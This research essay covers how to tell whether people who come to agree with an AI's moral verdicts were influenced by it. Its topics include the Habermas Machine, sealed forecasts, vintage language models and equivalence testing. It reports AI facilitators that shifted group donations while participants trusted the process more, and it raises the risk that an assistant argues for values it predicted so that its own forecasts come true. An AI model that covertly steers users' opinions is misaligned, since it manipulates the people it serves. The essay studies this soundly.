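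Organisers may also bring AI in themselves, since professional moderators are expensive. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask whether automated deliberation could extend some of the benefits of panels to the wider public. An AI that summarises the discussion or suggests what to consider next is more likely to affect the outcome than software that only manages the queue of speakers, which adds no arguments of its own.

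*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in two experiments with 879 people. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide real money between charities. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. This analysis was exploratory, and the typical shift was probably smaller. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI steered the results, so organisers can't rely on members to notice steering.

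Even an AI that only asks questions can affect when people form their views. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy such as police use of facial recognition, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and help them examine their own reasoning. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. The groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, although the same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions.

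Opinions changed by nearly the same total amount in all three conditions, but most of the change came before the group discussion in the chatbot condition and during it in the other two. Researchers who surveyed people only at the start and end would credit the discussion with changes that had followed a conversation with an AI. Equal amounts of change also don't prove that opinions moved in the same direction. A panel that prepares with such a chatbot may reason better, but its judgments can no longer serve as an unaided comparison for the AI's.

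### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine goes further by writing the statements that a group considers. Google DeepMind researchers built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with thousands of people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

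The members of a group, usually five people, first write their opinions in private. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statements. Members rank those statements and criticise the top one, again in private, and the system uses the criticisms to write a new set of statements.

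Members preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a separate set of 75 groups, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and agreement didn't change.

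The comparison with unmediated groups suggests that drafting a statement helped to change people's minds, although the researchers recruited those groups separately instead of assigning people at random. Groups converged by a similar amount when they had preferred a human mediator's statement, so convergence may not require an AI. But whoever drafts the statement chooses which reasons the group considers together.

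Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. To check whether the AI had steered the assembly, the researchers tested whether groups moved towards the side that their statements favoured. They found no significant link (p = 0.152) and concluded that AI bias hadn't caused the shifts.

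The check is useful, but it scores only how far a statement leans to one side. A statement about the dog could be balanced and still mention the dog's howling but not the owner's rent. The reported shifts are also measured only against members' own earlier answers, with no survey-only group to show how much opinion would have changed anyway.

The system's design also affects whose views count. The system's developers explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that changing the rule for counting the predicted votes could give minorities more weight. Critics see a deeper problem in such choices. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Palomo Hernández argues that the system's goals, training data and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for, while Volpe argues that optimising for consensus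 may conflict with deliberation itself.

The Habermas Machine can help groups find common ground, but it may be unsuitable for checking what people conclude without AI, because a language model drafts the group's statements. If a group that uses it concludes that leaving the dog alone is wrong, and a similar model gives the same verdict, the agreement may come partly from the AI's drafting.

### Why the panel has to go first

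A panel must record its final view before it sees the AI verdict. Otherwise some members may defer to the verdict and others may argue against it, and the discussion becomes about the AI's opinion. A few people who defer can influence the rest, since members tend to move towards views they hear others support. If the panel then agrees with the AI, nobody can tell how much of that agreement it would have reached alone.

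The people who write the briefing and choose the experts shouldn't know the AI's verdict either, because they could favour it without meaning to. The researchers should obtain that verdict before anyone publishes the panel's result, so that the model can't find the result online and repeat it. An independent organisation could hold the verdict, along with any forecast of the panel's conclusion, until the panel has finished.

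After that, showing the verdict to some members can't harm the comparison, and it provides extra information. Suppose the researchers reveal it to a random half of the dog panel, then ask everyone to answer again in private, without further discussion. Agreement stays at 62% among those who don't see the verdict and rises to 65% among those who do.

AI influence after deliberation = 65 − 62 = 3 points

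In the earlier year-long example, the bare verdict moved people by 13 points. A smaller effect on the panel would suggest that people defer less when they have already studied a question. To test this properly, the researchers would also have to reveal the verdict to a random half of the survey-only group, because the two examples differ in other ways besides deliberation.

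## Forecasting which verdicts people will come to endorse

Researchers can make an AI look better than it is if they compare its verdicts with a panel's afterwards and choose which questions to report, even if the panel reached its view without AI. Suppose an AI has given verdicts on 100 moral questions, and opinion on each has since moved at random towards or away from its verdict. About 50 of the verdicts will have gained support. A researcher who reports only ten of those can make it look as if the AI predicted where moral opinion was heading.

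A researcher can report whichever age group, date or rating scale makes a verdict look most successful. Recording the forecast in advance prevents this, because it fixes the verdict, population, date and measure before anyone can pick out the successes.

The forecast must also be about people who haven't been exposed to the AI. If an AI forecasts that 70% of its users will agree with it and then tries to persuade them, it may only be predicting its own persuasiveness. In the year-long dog study, the AI could have correctly forecast 70% agreement after arguing for its verdict and 65% disagreement after arguing against it. A forecast that agreement in the unexposed group would rise from 40% to 55% could have come true only if people changed their minds without the AI's help.

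### Sealing and scoring the forecasts

A forecasting study could work like this:

1. The researchers choose verdicts that the AI holds but only a minority of people share. They pick them from one survey and measure opening support in a new one, to avoid regression to the mean.
2. They add some minority verdicts that the AI rejects. Otherwise, a rule that every unpopular view gains support might do as well as the AI.
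3. They record a direction, a probability and a date for each verdict, and give the file to an independent organisation. They also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed it.
4. They keep the forecasts from participants and from anyone who writes material for them.
5. The unexposed group reflects on the questions, alone or in panels.
6. The researchers survey the group again on the stated date and score every forecast.

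They could simply count how many directions were right, but this treats a hesitant forecast the same as a confident one. The Brier score takes confidence into account. It squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if support rose and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast that support will rise with 80% probability:

Score if support rises = (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

Score if it doesn't = (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

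Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives ten predictions an 80% chance each and eight come true, the average score is 0.16. A forecaster who claimed certainty all ten times would have scored 0.20 with the same eight successes, so exaggerating confidence makes the score worse.

Forecasts of small changes in opinion are hard to score fairly. Suppose support really rises by 2 percentage points, and a fifth of 400 participants change sides in either direction. The survey will fail to show a rise about one time in five. Researchers can reduce this problem by questioning more people or by forecasting only changes above a certain size.

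### What guessing would achieve

The table shows how often two unimpressive methods would get at least 80% of directions right.

| Result | Tossing a coin | A rule that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more right out of 10 | 5.5% | 17% |
| 16 or more right out of 20 | 0.6% | 5% |

Ten verdicts are therefore too few for a convincing test. Twenty may be too few as well, because these figures assume that each verdict is a separate test. If several verdicts concern lonely dogs, caged parrots and rabbits in hutches, a general rise in sympathy for animals will increase endorsement of them all. In the extreme case, the twenty verdicts form five groups of four, and the verdicts within each group always change together. Guessing each group by coin flip would then get at least four groups right, and so 16 or more verdicts, 19% of the time.

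A coin flip is also too weak a baseline. According to *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, American opinion on moral issues has moved consistently in a liberal direction, with a few exceptions. Anyone who extended these trends would probably beat a coin flip, even without moral insight, and an AI that has read about them can do the same.

Researchers can test whether the AI does better than the trend rule by looking at the verdicts on which the two disagree. Suppose the AI gets 16 of 20 directions right and the rule gets 13. They disagree on seven verdicts, and the AI is right about five of those. Coin flips would get at least five of seven right 23% of the time, so the AI's score is only weak evidence that it can do better than extend a trend, even though 16 of 20 looked very unlikely to be luck.

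### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

The closest precedent for forecasting considered views is a study of non-moral questions, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict what people would conclude after thinking about a question, partly from their quick answers, which are faster to collect than careful answers that can take hours. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the research organisation Ought described the project as a step towards AI systems that can reproduce careful human judgment.

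Volunteers did two tasks. In one, they judged which of two quantities was larger, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds and could change it during the next 60, then again during a further 180. In the other task, they judged whether politicians' statements were true. They could search the web, and the time limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments.

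Algorithms then predicted slow judgments that the researchers had held back. The researchers scored the predictions much like Brier forecasts, but compared each one with the person's own answer instead of the truth. The best algorithm had an average error of 0.098 on the estimation task and 0.123 on the political one, versus 0.138 and 0.137 for always predicting 50%. It ignored the question's wording and who was answering. It relied on other answers to the same question, so it could not have predicted answers to a question nobody had answered yet.

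Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test of the idea, for several reasons. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the team had hoped. Most people answered only a few questions, so it was hard to tell real differences between people from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn which kinds people find difficult.

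Today's language models would probably handle the wording of questions much better, but a better model won't help if slow and quick judgments are too similar. If almost everyone keeps their first answer about the dog, a forecast of no change is nearly unbeatable. A moral version of the study would therefore need questions on which reflection changes minds, and probably days of reflection instead of minutes. Evans and colleagues suggested choosing tasks that need more thought, collecting more answers from each person and including questions without a factual answer.

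### Forecasts of public moral opinion

Later systems have mostly predicted ordinary moral reactions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi to reproduce everyday judgments, for example, that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. No published study seems to have recorded an AI's forecasts of the moral views that unexposed people would hold after reflection.

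The closest work forecasts public opinion without using an AI's verdicts. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) made forecasts for 102 opinions before the release of new data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Their theory is that a moral opinion spreads if it is easier to justify than its opposite using arguments that both liberals and conservatives accept, such as arguments about harm or fairness.

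The researchers measure an opinion's argument advantage by showing people a list of general arguments and asking which ones support each side. Suppose 60% of people choose an argument about harm as a reason to call leaving the dog wrong, and 20% choose the same argument as a reason to call it acceptable. The difference is 0.4. The argument advantage is the average difference across all the widely accepted arguments, and the researchers combine it with past trends to predict how fast opinion will change.

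The new survey covered 60 of the 102 opinions. The errors in the table are in squared percentage points.

| Forecasting method | Average squared error | Directions right |
|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 29.7 | 68% |
| Extending past trends | 29.7 | 60% |
| Predicting no change | 32.7 | – |

The theory passed the test that Strimling and colleagues had preregistered, because its error was significantly lower than the error from predicting no change. But the typical error fell only from about 5.7 percentage points to 5.4, and extending past trends did just as well.

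The directions look more impressive, since guessing would get at least 41 of 60 right only 0.3% of the time. But the 60 opinions fall into 21 themes, and several opinions are about abortion, for example. If opinions within a theme always moved together, the result would be more like 14 right out of 21, which guessing would match or beat 9% of the time. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two figures.

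Strimling and colleagues then removed 14 opinions that they linked to the attack on the US Capitol and the protests after George Floyd's murder. This raised the theory's success rate to 76%, compared with 61% for extending trends. The link is plausible, because one event can move opinion faster than years of argument. But they chose the exclusion after seeing the results, so the higher rate deserves less weight. The pandemic had also forced the survey to move from face-to-face interviews to the web, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Some of the apparent changes in opinion may therefore reflect a change in who answered.

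The theory fits past opinion trends much better than it predicted later ones. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and past trends across 35 policies, which means argument advantage explains 62% of the variation in those trends. The recorded forecasts explained 13% of the variation in opinion change. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since survey errors matter more over three years than over decades.

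The Americans in this survey had answered by May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can't have produced the changes. Chatbots could influence the changes covered by the later forecasts, which run to 2030. The survey also records everyday opinion rather than endorsement.

### Models that have read nothing after 1930

Researchers could avoid waiting years for results by testing an AI on moral changes that have already happened, provided it has never read about them. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggests training models only on text from before a given date and comparing their forecasts with what happened next. This would suit moral questions particularly well because ChatGPT didn't exist between 1930 and 2020, so it couldn't have influenced anyone who changed their mind in that period.

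In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one such model, which they trained on English text from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its moral judgments. Beforehand, both groups thought that people had valued kindness and honesty more 100 years ago than they do now. Talking to talkie narrowed that perceived gap by 0.79 points more on a seven-point scale than talking to GPT-5.5 did.

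The experiment's materials would be useful for testing whether talkie could foresee moral change, which the experiment didn't do. Yakura and colleagues took their moral questions from old polls, including a 1936 question about whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Researchers could ask talkie for its own verdict on such questions and for a forecast of which answers would gain support by 1970 and 2000, then compare both with later polls.

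Researchers choosing the questions would already know how opinion changed, so they could favour the model without meaning to. Yakura and colleagues selected 12 of about 420 possible questions, which was reasonable for their purpose. A forecasting test, however, should use every suitable question that pollsters repeated, or a random sample of them. Even a long list may provide few independent tests, because changes in views on women's work, interracial marriage and homosexuality may all have been part of one broad shift.

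### How later text would spoil the test

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its reasoning. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *TEMPO* that models asked to reason from a past date used later knowledge in 2% to 13% of their reasoning. Special training reduced this to between 0.6% and 3.7%.

Further training on old text doesn't solve the problem either. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, trained versions of Llama 3 on writing from each of nine centuries and had AI systems try to predict later centuries' values. But even the 13th-century version started from a modern model that had probably been trained on text about the abolition of slavery. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models had limited success in reflecting historical trends in values. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025)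 concludes that this kind of training alone is unlikely to remove the risk of anachronism.

Training a model only on old text works much better, but some later text still gets in. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that their model could answer a question about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a long-running series that the library records had dated by its first volume. They found signs of such leaks for at most 0.6% of the later events they tested.

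Luo and colleagues point out that leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. A mention of a 1964 law is obvious evidence of leakage in a model with a 1913 training cutoff, but sympathy for racial equality isn't, because some people already held that view in 1913.

Modern values can also enter when developers train a model built on old text to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used one version of Claude to rate talkie's answers and another to chat with it, and they say this inevitably made its behaviour less true to its period. The ratings measured how well talkie followed instructions, but they may still have favoured answers that sound right today. If talkie picked up the values of 2026 this way, its answers would look like a forecast of a century of moral change. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the wording of their model's training answers from passages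 written before 1913.

Even a slight leak can distort the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that the benefit isn't proportional to the amount leaked. Suppose a model would honestly give a 40% chance to a change that did happen, and leaked text moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%:

Honest score = (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36

Score after the leak = (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

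Half of the leaked information has removed three-quarters of the error.

Researchers often look for leaks by checking whether a model forecasts events from before its training cutoff better than events after it. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't measure leakage. They gave five leading models only questions whose answers became known after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, so their accuracy normally declines on later questions. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing a model with an outside reference, such as a similar model that can't have seen the answers. For talkie, researchers could train a second version on more strictly filtered text and see whether its moral forecasts get worse.

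Owain Evans, who also led the 2018 project, thinks no old collection can be entirely free of later influence, because what people preserve depends on what they care about. If libraries kept more pamphlets by campaigners for women's votes than by their opponents, a model trained on those libraries would have an unfair hint about who won.

### Predicting opinion and judging well

A model could pass all of these tests by predicting moral fashion well. A forecaster in 1905 who expected more Americans to support the forced sterilisation of people with disabilities would probably have scored well over the next twenty years.

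Knowing the right answer doesn't necessarily help with predicting people, either. Evans and colleagues' 2018 comparison included an artificial forecaster that had access to the true answers and predicted that everyone would be certain of them. Its errors were 0.216 and 0.242, much worse than always predicting 50%. An AI with excellent moral judgment might likewise forecast poorly if it predicted that people would reach the same judgments it did.

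Researchers should therefore ask for the AI's verdict and its forecast separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) makes a similar distinction by asking models whether it is right to report someone, whether people do, and whether the model itself would. A forecasting study would ask the AI whether leaving the dog is wrong, then whether more people will think so after reflection.

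An AI's forecasting accuracy can differ widely from the share of its verdicts that people move towards. Suppose an AI holds ten minority verdicts and correctly forecasts that six will gain support and four will lose it. Its forecasting record is perfect, but people moved towards only six of its verdicts, and ten fair coin flips would give six or more heads 38% of the time. A study of whether people converge on the AI's moral views should count the verdicts that gained support.

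### Forecasts that come true because people hear them

People sometimes change their answers when they learn that they are in a minority, and a published forecast can lead them to expect that they soon will be. Campaigners could use a favourable forecast to raise money, and politicians could change sides early. Others may hold their views more firmly because they dislike being told what they will think, which would make the forecast less likely to come true.

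Some moral forecasts are already public. The Institute for Futures Studies' *74 predictions on moral and political development* lets anyone look up how Strimling and his colleagues expect opinion to change on each issue. According to a press release, the 2022 work *The triumph of secular individualism* gives a clear picture of what societies will look like in the near future. Neither is likely to have much effect on how Americans answer surveys, but the same forecast from an assistant with a billion users might.

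An AI could also help fulfil a forecast without announcing it. Qiu and colleagues want to stop AI systems from entrenching today's moral mistakes, and one of their methods predicts future values and trains a model to hold them. If a company did this with a popular assistant, the assistant might argue for the predicted values, and users' growing agreement would then seem to confirm the prediction. Qiu and colleagues recognise that people and AI systems can influence each other, and one of their tests simulates this by using an AI's output to train a model that represents the human population.

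Sealing a forecast keeps it from influencing opinion, but researchers can also measure that influence. They could find two AI systems that disagree about where opinion on the dog is heading and show each system's real forecast to a different group, so that no one is lied to. A third group would see neither. Suppose agreement ends at 55% in the third group, 59% among people who read that it will rise and 52% among those who read that it will fall. Reading the forecast of a rise then raised agreement by 4 points, and anyone who had published that forecast at the start would have to subtract those 4 points from the observed rise before counting the rest as independent convergence.

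## One study that combines the designs

Each design rules out only some explanations for agreement with an AI, so researchers could combine the designs in a single study of one moral question. No published study seems to have done this. The version below is a proposal that uses the question about the dog, and all its results are invented.

### From sealed verdict to donation

The study would take about fifteen months:

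1. The researchers ask the AI many times, in new conversations, whether it is wrong to leave the dog alone most weekdays. They seal its usual verdict together with its forecast of what people will think after a year, and preregister the analysis.
2. They survey participants' views on the dog and on twenty other subjects, and ask how often they use chatbots.
3. They randomly assign participants to groups.
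4. Four times during the year, participants read their group's material, if it has any, and write down what they think. Each session lasts 20 minutes.
5. Right after the last session, everyone says whether leaving the dog is wrong and how confident they are.
6. Three months later, the researchers ask again in a survey that looks unrelated.
7. Finally, participants receive £1, which they can keep or give to a charity that walks dogs while their owners work.

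The survey comes before random assignment because, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns, collecting baseline answers afterwards can introduce bias. Attention checks should also come before assignment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr screened out careless participants before assigning anyone to a group, so the chatbot couldn't affect who stayed in the sample.

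The AI writes all the material before the study starts. According to the guidelines, companies can update a model without notice, and people in the same group would then talk to different AIs. Fixed texts prevent both this and mirroring. But participants can't argue with a text, so the study may underestimate or overestimate the effect of a conversation.

Researchers should check that the AI will argue both sides. In a pilot by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the chatbot refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten attempts. After they reworded the policy, the chatbot complied all ten times.

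### Seven groups

Everyone spends the same total time answering the same open prompt, so the groups differ only in what they read. The end-of-year figures come from the earlier examples.

| Group | Agreement at the end of the year | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reflection | 55% | 56% |
| AI verdict only | 68% | 58% |
| AI reasons only | 62% | 61% |
| AI case for the verdict | 70% | 62% |
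| AI case against the verdict | 35% | 48% |
| Both cases, with the AI's own verdict argued last | 64% | 60% |
| Both cases, with the AI's own verdict argued first | 52% | 56% |

All groups start at about 40%. Each one-sided case includes reasons and a verdict. To avoid inventing a verdict for the case against, the researchers can use one of the rare answers in which the same AI called leaving the dog acceptable, or a verdict from another model.

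Six of the groups are each compared with the same reflection group. Six separate two-group studies would need twelve groups of the same size instead of seven. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* describes this saving as a main attraction of such designs in medicine.

### Why "no influence" needs its own test

Suppose a small version of the study has 100 people per group, and agreement is 60% among people who read the AI verdict and 55% in the reflection group. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 19 points. The verdict may have had no effect, or a larger effect than the AI's whole case has in the main example.

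Researchers often misread a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading journals, and 36% to 63% of those estimates failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was negligible.

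*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains to psychologists how to run tests of this kind. These tests can show that an influence is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. The researchers choose a margin, here 5 points, and then test the assumption that the AI raised agreement by at least that much and the assumption that it lowered agreement by at least that much. If the data contradict both, any influence probably lies between those limits.

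Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side. These are possible results with a margin of 5 points:

| People per group | Difference found | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
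|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | −9 to 19 | −7 to 17 | Inconclusive |
| 1,710 | 1 point | −2.3 to 4.3 | −1.8 to 3.8 | Any influence is smaller than 5 points |
| 1,710 | 3 points | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.2 to 5.8 | Inconclusive |
| 5,000 | 3 points | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | There is an influence, but it is smaller than 5 points |

The researchers have to justify the margin. If they expect agreement to rise by about 15 points unaided, an AI influence below 5 points would mean that at least three-quarters of the total rise was independent convergence. That is a reasonable standard for saying that people converged mostly on their own, though others might prefer a stricter one.

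Researchers also have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the data. According to *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018), a margin that is too small gives the test little power, and one that is too large makes a claim of equivalence meaningless. With a margin of 20 points, the AI's 15-point influence in the main example would count as negligible.

### How many people the study needs

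Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. To have 80% power to detect a 5-point difference when agreement is near 50%, the researchers need:

People per group = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half of people say yes (0.5 × 0.5). The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. To show that a true zero lies within 5 points, they can use the formula in *Some theory on equivalence trials*:

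People per group = 2 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,710

Here 1.645 replaces 1.96 because each test is one-sided, and 1.28 replaces 0.84 because chance could push the estimate too far in either direction.

The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that the AI has no influence. If the true influence were 2 points, a study with 1,710 people per group would have only about a 54% chance of showing that it was below 5 points. Bringing that chance back to 80% would take about 3,440 people per group. Flight and Julious (2016), in *Practical guide to sample size calculations*, note that no direct formula covers this case, so researchers have to try different sample sizes until the power is high enough. They also use the stricter 95% interval for most equivalence trials. Using it here would raise the 1,710 to about 2,100.

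Contamination increases the numbers further. If it leaves only 70% of the intended contrast between groups, a 5-point influence shows up as 3.5 points:

People per group = 1,570 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 3,200

Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, gives almost the same multiplier for medical trials, where 30% contamination roughly doubles the required sample. He concludes that at higher rates, randomising whole groups can become more efficient than randomising individuals.

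Contamination is a worse problem for equivalence tests because it makes the groups more alike, and so makes it easier to claim "no influence". If contamination reduces the contrast between groups to 70% of what was intended, a true influence of 6 points would appear as 4.2, which is inside the margin. Researchers therefore need to shrink the margin to 3.5 points, which requires about 3,500 people per group.

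A larger sample won't help if contamination biases the comparison. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* warns that this can happen when contamination differs between groups. In the dog study, people who read a bare verdict might ask their own chatbot to explain it, while the reflection group has less reason to ask. The verdict-only group's results would then include some of the effect of reasons.

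The researchers also have to allow for dropout. If a fifth of participants leave before the follow-up, each group must start with about 2,140 people to end with 1,710.

### Reading the results

| Pattern | What it supports | Rival explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The reflection group moves towards the verdict | Independent convergence | The AI's arguments reached the group through other people |
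| People move only after exposure to the AI | AI influence | They would have reached the verdict later without it |
| The AI's two cases move people equally far | Agreement after hearing one case is weak evidence for its verdict | There are good reasons on both sides |
| The AI group's lead vanishes by the follow-up | The influence was temporary | People forgot a good reason, or the wrong people dropped out |

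The reflection group's rise from 40% to 55% shows the first pattern. Because the researchers sealed the AI verdict beforehand, they can't have chosen it to fit the result. The rise might still come from a campaign by vets. That would count as independent convergence, but it wouldn't show that reflection alone leads to the verdict.

For the second pattern, suppose the reflection group had stayed at 40% and the group that read the AI's case had reached 55%. The whole 15-point rise would then be AI influence. The verdict-only and reasons-only groups could help show whether deference explains the rise.

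To conclude that the reflection group's answers didn't shift overall, the researchers need an equivalence test comparing that group's first and second answers. This is easier than comparing two groups because the same people answer twice. If 10% of 1,710 people switch in each direction, the 90% confidence interval around zero net change extends only about 1.8 percentage points either way.

The example comes close to the third pattern but doesn't establish it. With 1,710 people per group, the difference between the two effects (15 − 20 = −5 points) has a 95% confidence interval of about −11 to 1, so the researchers can't determine whether the effects are equal. If the effects are truly equal, showing that they differ by less than 5 points would require about 5,140 people per group, because errors in the reflection group's result count twice. The researchers would also have to rule out that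 one case was better prepared.

The verdict-only group shows the fourth pattern. Its lead over the reflection group falls from 13 points to 2. With 1,710 people still in each group, the 90% interval is −0.8 to 4.8, so any remaining influence is probably below 5 points. If a fifth of each group had dropped out, the interval would be −1.1 to 5.1, and the result would be inconclusive.

The reflection group didn't catch up in this case. Its agreement rose by only 1 point, while agreement in the verdict-only group fell by 10. If the verdict-only group also donates no more than the reflection group, that fits with a temporary influence, although a small difference could go undetected.

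More than one pattern can hold at once. In the example, people moved towards the verdict without the AI, and the AI could still move them a long way in either direction.

### Many comparisons, many verdicts

Seven groups allow 21 comparisons between pairs, even before the researchers look at confidence or donations. With so many tests, some differences will probably look significant by chance. The guidelines recommend naming one primary outcome in advance. For the dog study, this would be agreement at the end of the year, and the main comparison would be the AI's case for its verdict against unaided reflection.

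The researchers can then test the other comparisons in a fixed order and stop at the first one that fails, a method called hierarchical testing. Medical researchers often make no correction. In *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, Lee, Jacques and colleagues (2025) found that only 33 of 90 British trials with three or more groups adjusted their analysis for multiple tests.

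Leaving out a correction for multiple comparisons can be reasonable. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* that trials of distinct treatments shouldn't have to adjust just because they share a comparison group. That seems fair if the researchers report the effects of the AI's reasons and its verdict separately. It would not be fair to test both without a correction and claim that "the AI influences people" if either result is significant.

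The problem grows when researchers test many moral verdicts. Suppose the AI has no influence on any of 20 verdicts, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate. If the tests are independent:

Chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% threshold by 20. Each test then has a false-positive rate of 0.25%, and detecting a 5-point influence requires about 2,990 people per group instead of 1,570. The guidelines suggest a threshold of 0.5% for any new claim about AI's effects, which would require about 2,660 people per group. They allow a less strict threshold for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

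To claim that the AI influenced none of the 20 verdicts, the researchers need all 20 equivalence tests to succeed. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all 20 will succeed only about 1% of the time, even when the claim is true. Reporting only the verdicts whose tests succeeded would bring back the problem of selection.

### What to drop when money is short

Seven groups of 1,710 people add up to about 12,000 participants, or 24,500 if contamination reduces the contrast between groups to 70% of its full size. The researchers can save money in two ways before dropping any groups.

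Researchers can make the shared reflection group larger and the AI groups smaller. *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* recommends square-root allocation for trials with several treatments. With six AI groups, the reflection group would be about 2.4 (√6) times as large as each AI group. A study with about 1,210 people in each AI group and 2,950 in the reflection group, 10,200 in total, would measure each AI group's lead over the reflection group as precisely as before. Comparisons between two AI groups would be less precise.

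They can also use people's opening answers to explain some of the variation in their final ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed in their planning that opening answers would explain 45% of the variation. In the dog study, opening answers would explain about 28% if 20% of people came to agree during the year and 5% stopped agreeing. If that held in every group, the 10,200 would fall to about 7,300.

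If that is still too expensive, the researchers should drop the verdict-only and reasons-only groups first. These groups help explain how the AI influences people, but the researchers can measure the size of that influence without them. According to the guidelines, tests of interactions, such as the overlap between verdict and reasons, need about four times the usual sample. Even with 1,710 people per group, the study would detect a 5-point overlap only slightly more than half the time.

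The researchers should next cut the two groups that read both cases. They would then lose their best measure of what people endorse after hearing both sides, so they might prefer to keep one smaller group, with half reading the cases in one order and half in the other.

The study should keep the reflection group, the two groups in which the AI argues opposing cases, the baseline and the follow-up, because the main comparisons depend on them. With 1,710 people in each, the three groups need 5,130 participants, or about 3,700 if using baseline answers improves precision by the same amount.

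A cheaper study with only about 175 people per group would still have 80% power to detect an influence as large as 15 points. But if it finds no significant difference, the researchers should call the result inconclusive.

### Other countries and other models

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model in one country, using policies on which earlier participants had been relatively easy to persuade. All of these policies ranked in roughly the top third of the original pool for persuasion. This selection was sensible for testing whether disclosure reduces persuasion, but the average effect probably overstates how far the chatbot would move people on a typical policy.

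The dog study would have similar limits. In a country where most dogs live outdoors and wander freely, people may understand "leaving a dog alone" differently, and the same AI text could seem irrelevant. People who already use chatbots every day might also respond differently from people who don't.

Changing the model could reverse the interpretation. If another AI's verdict is that leaving the dog is acceptable, the same rise from 40% to 55% in the reflection group is movement away from that verdict.

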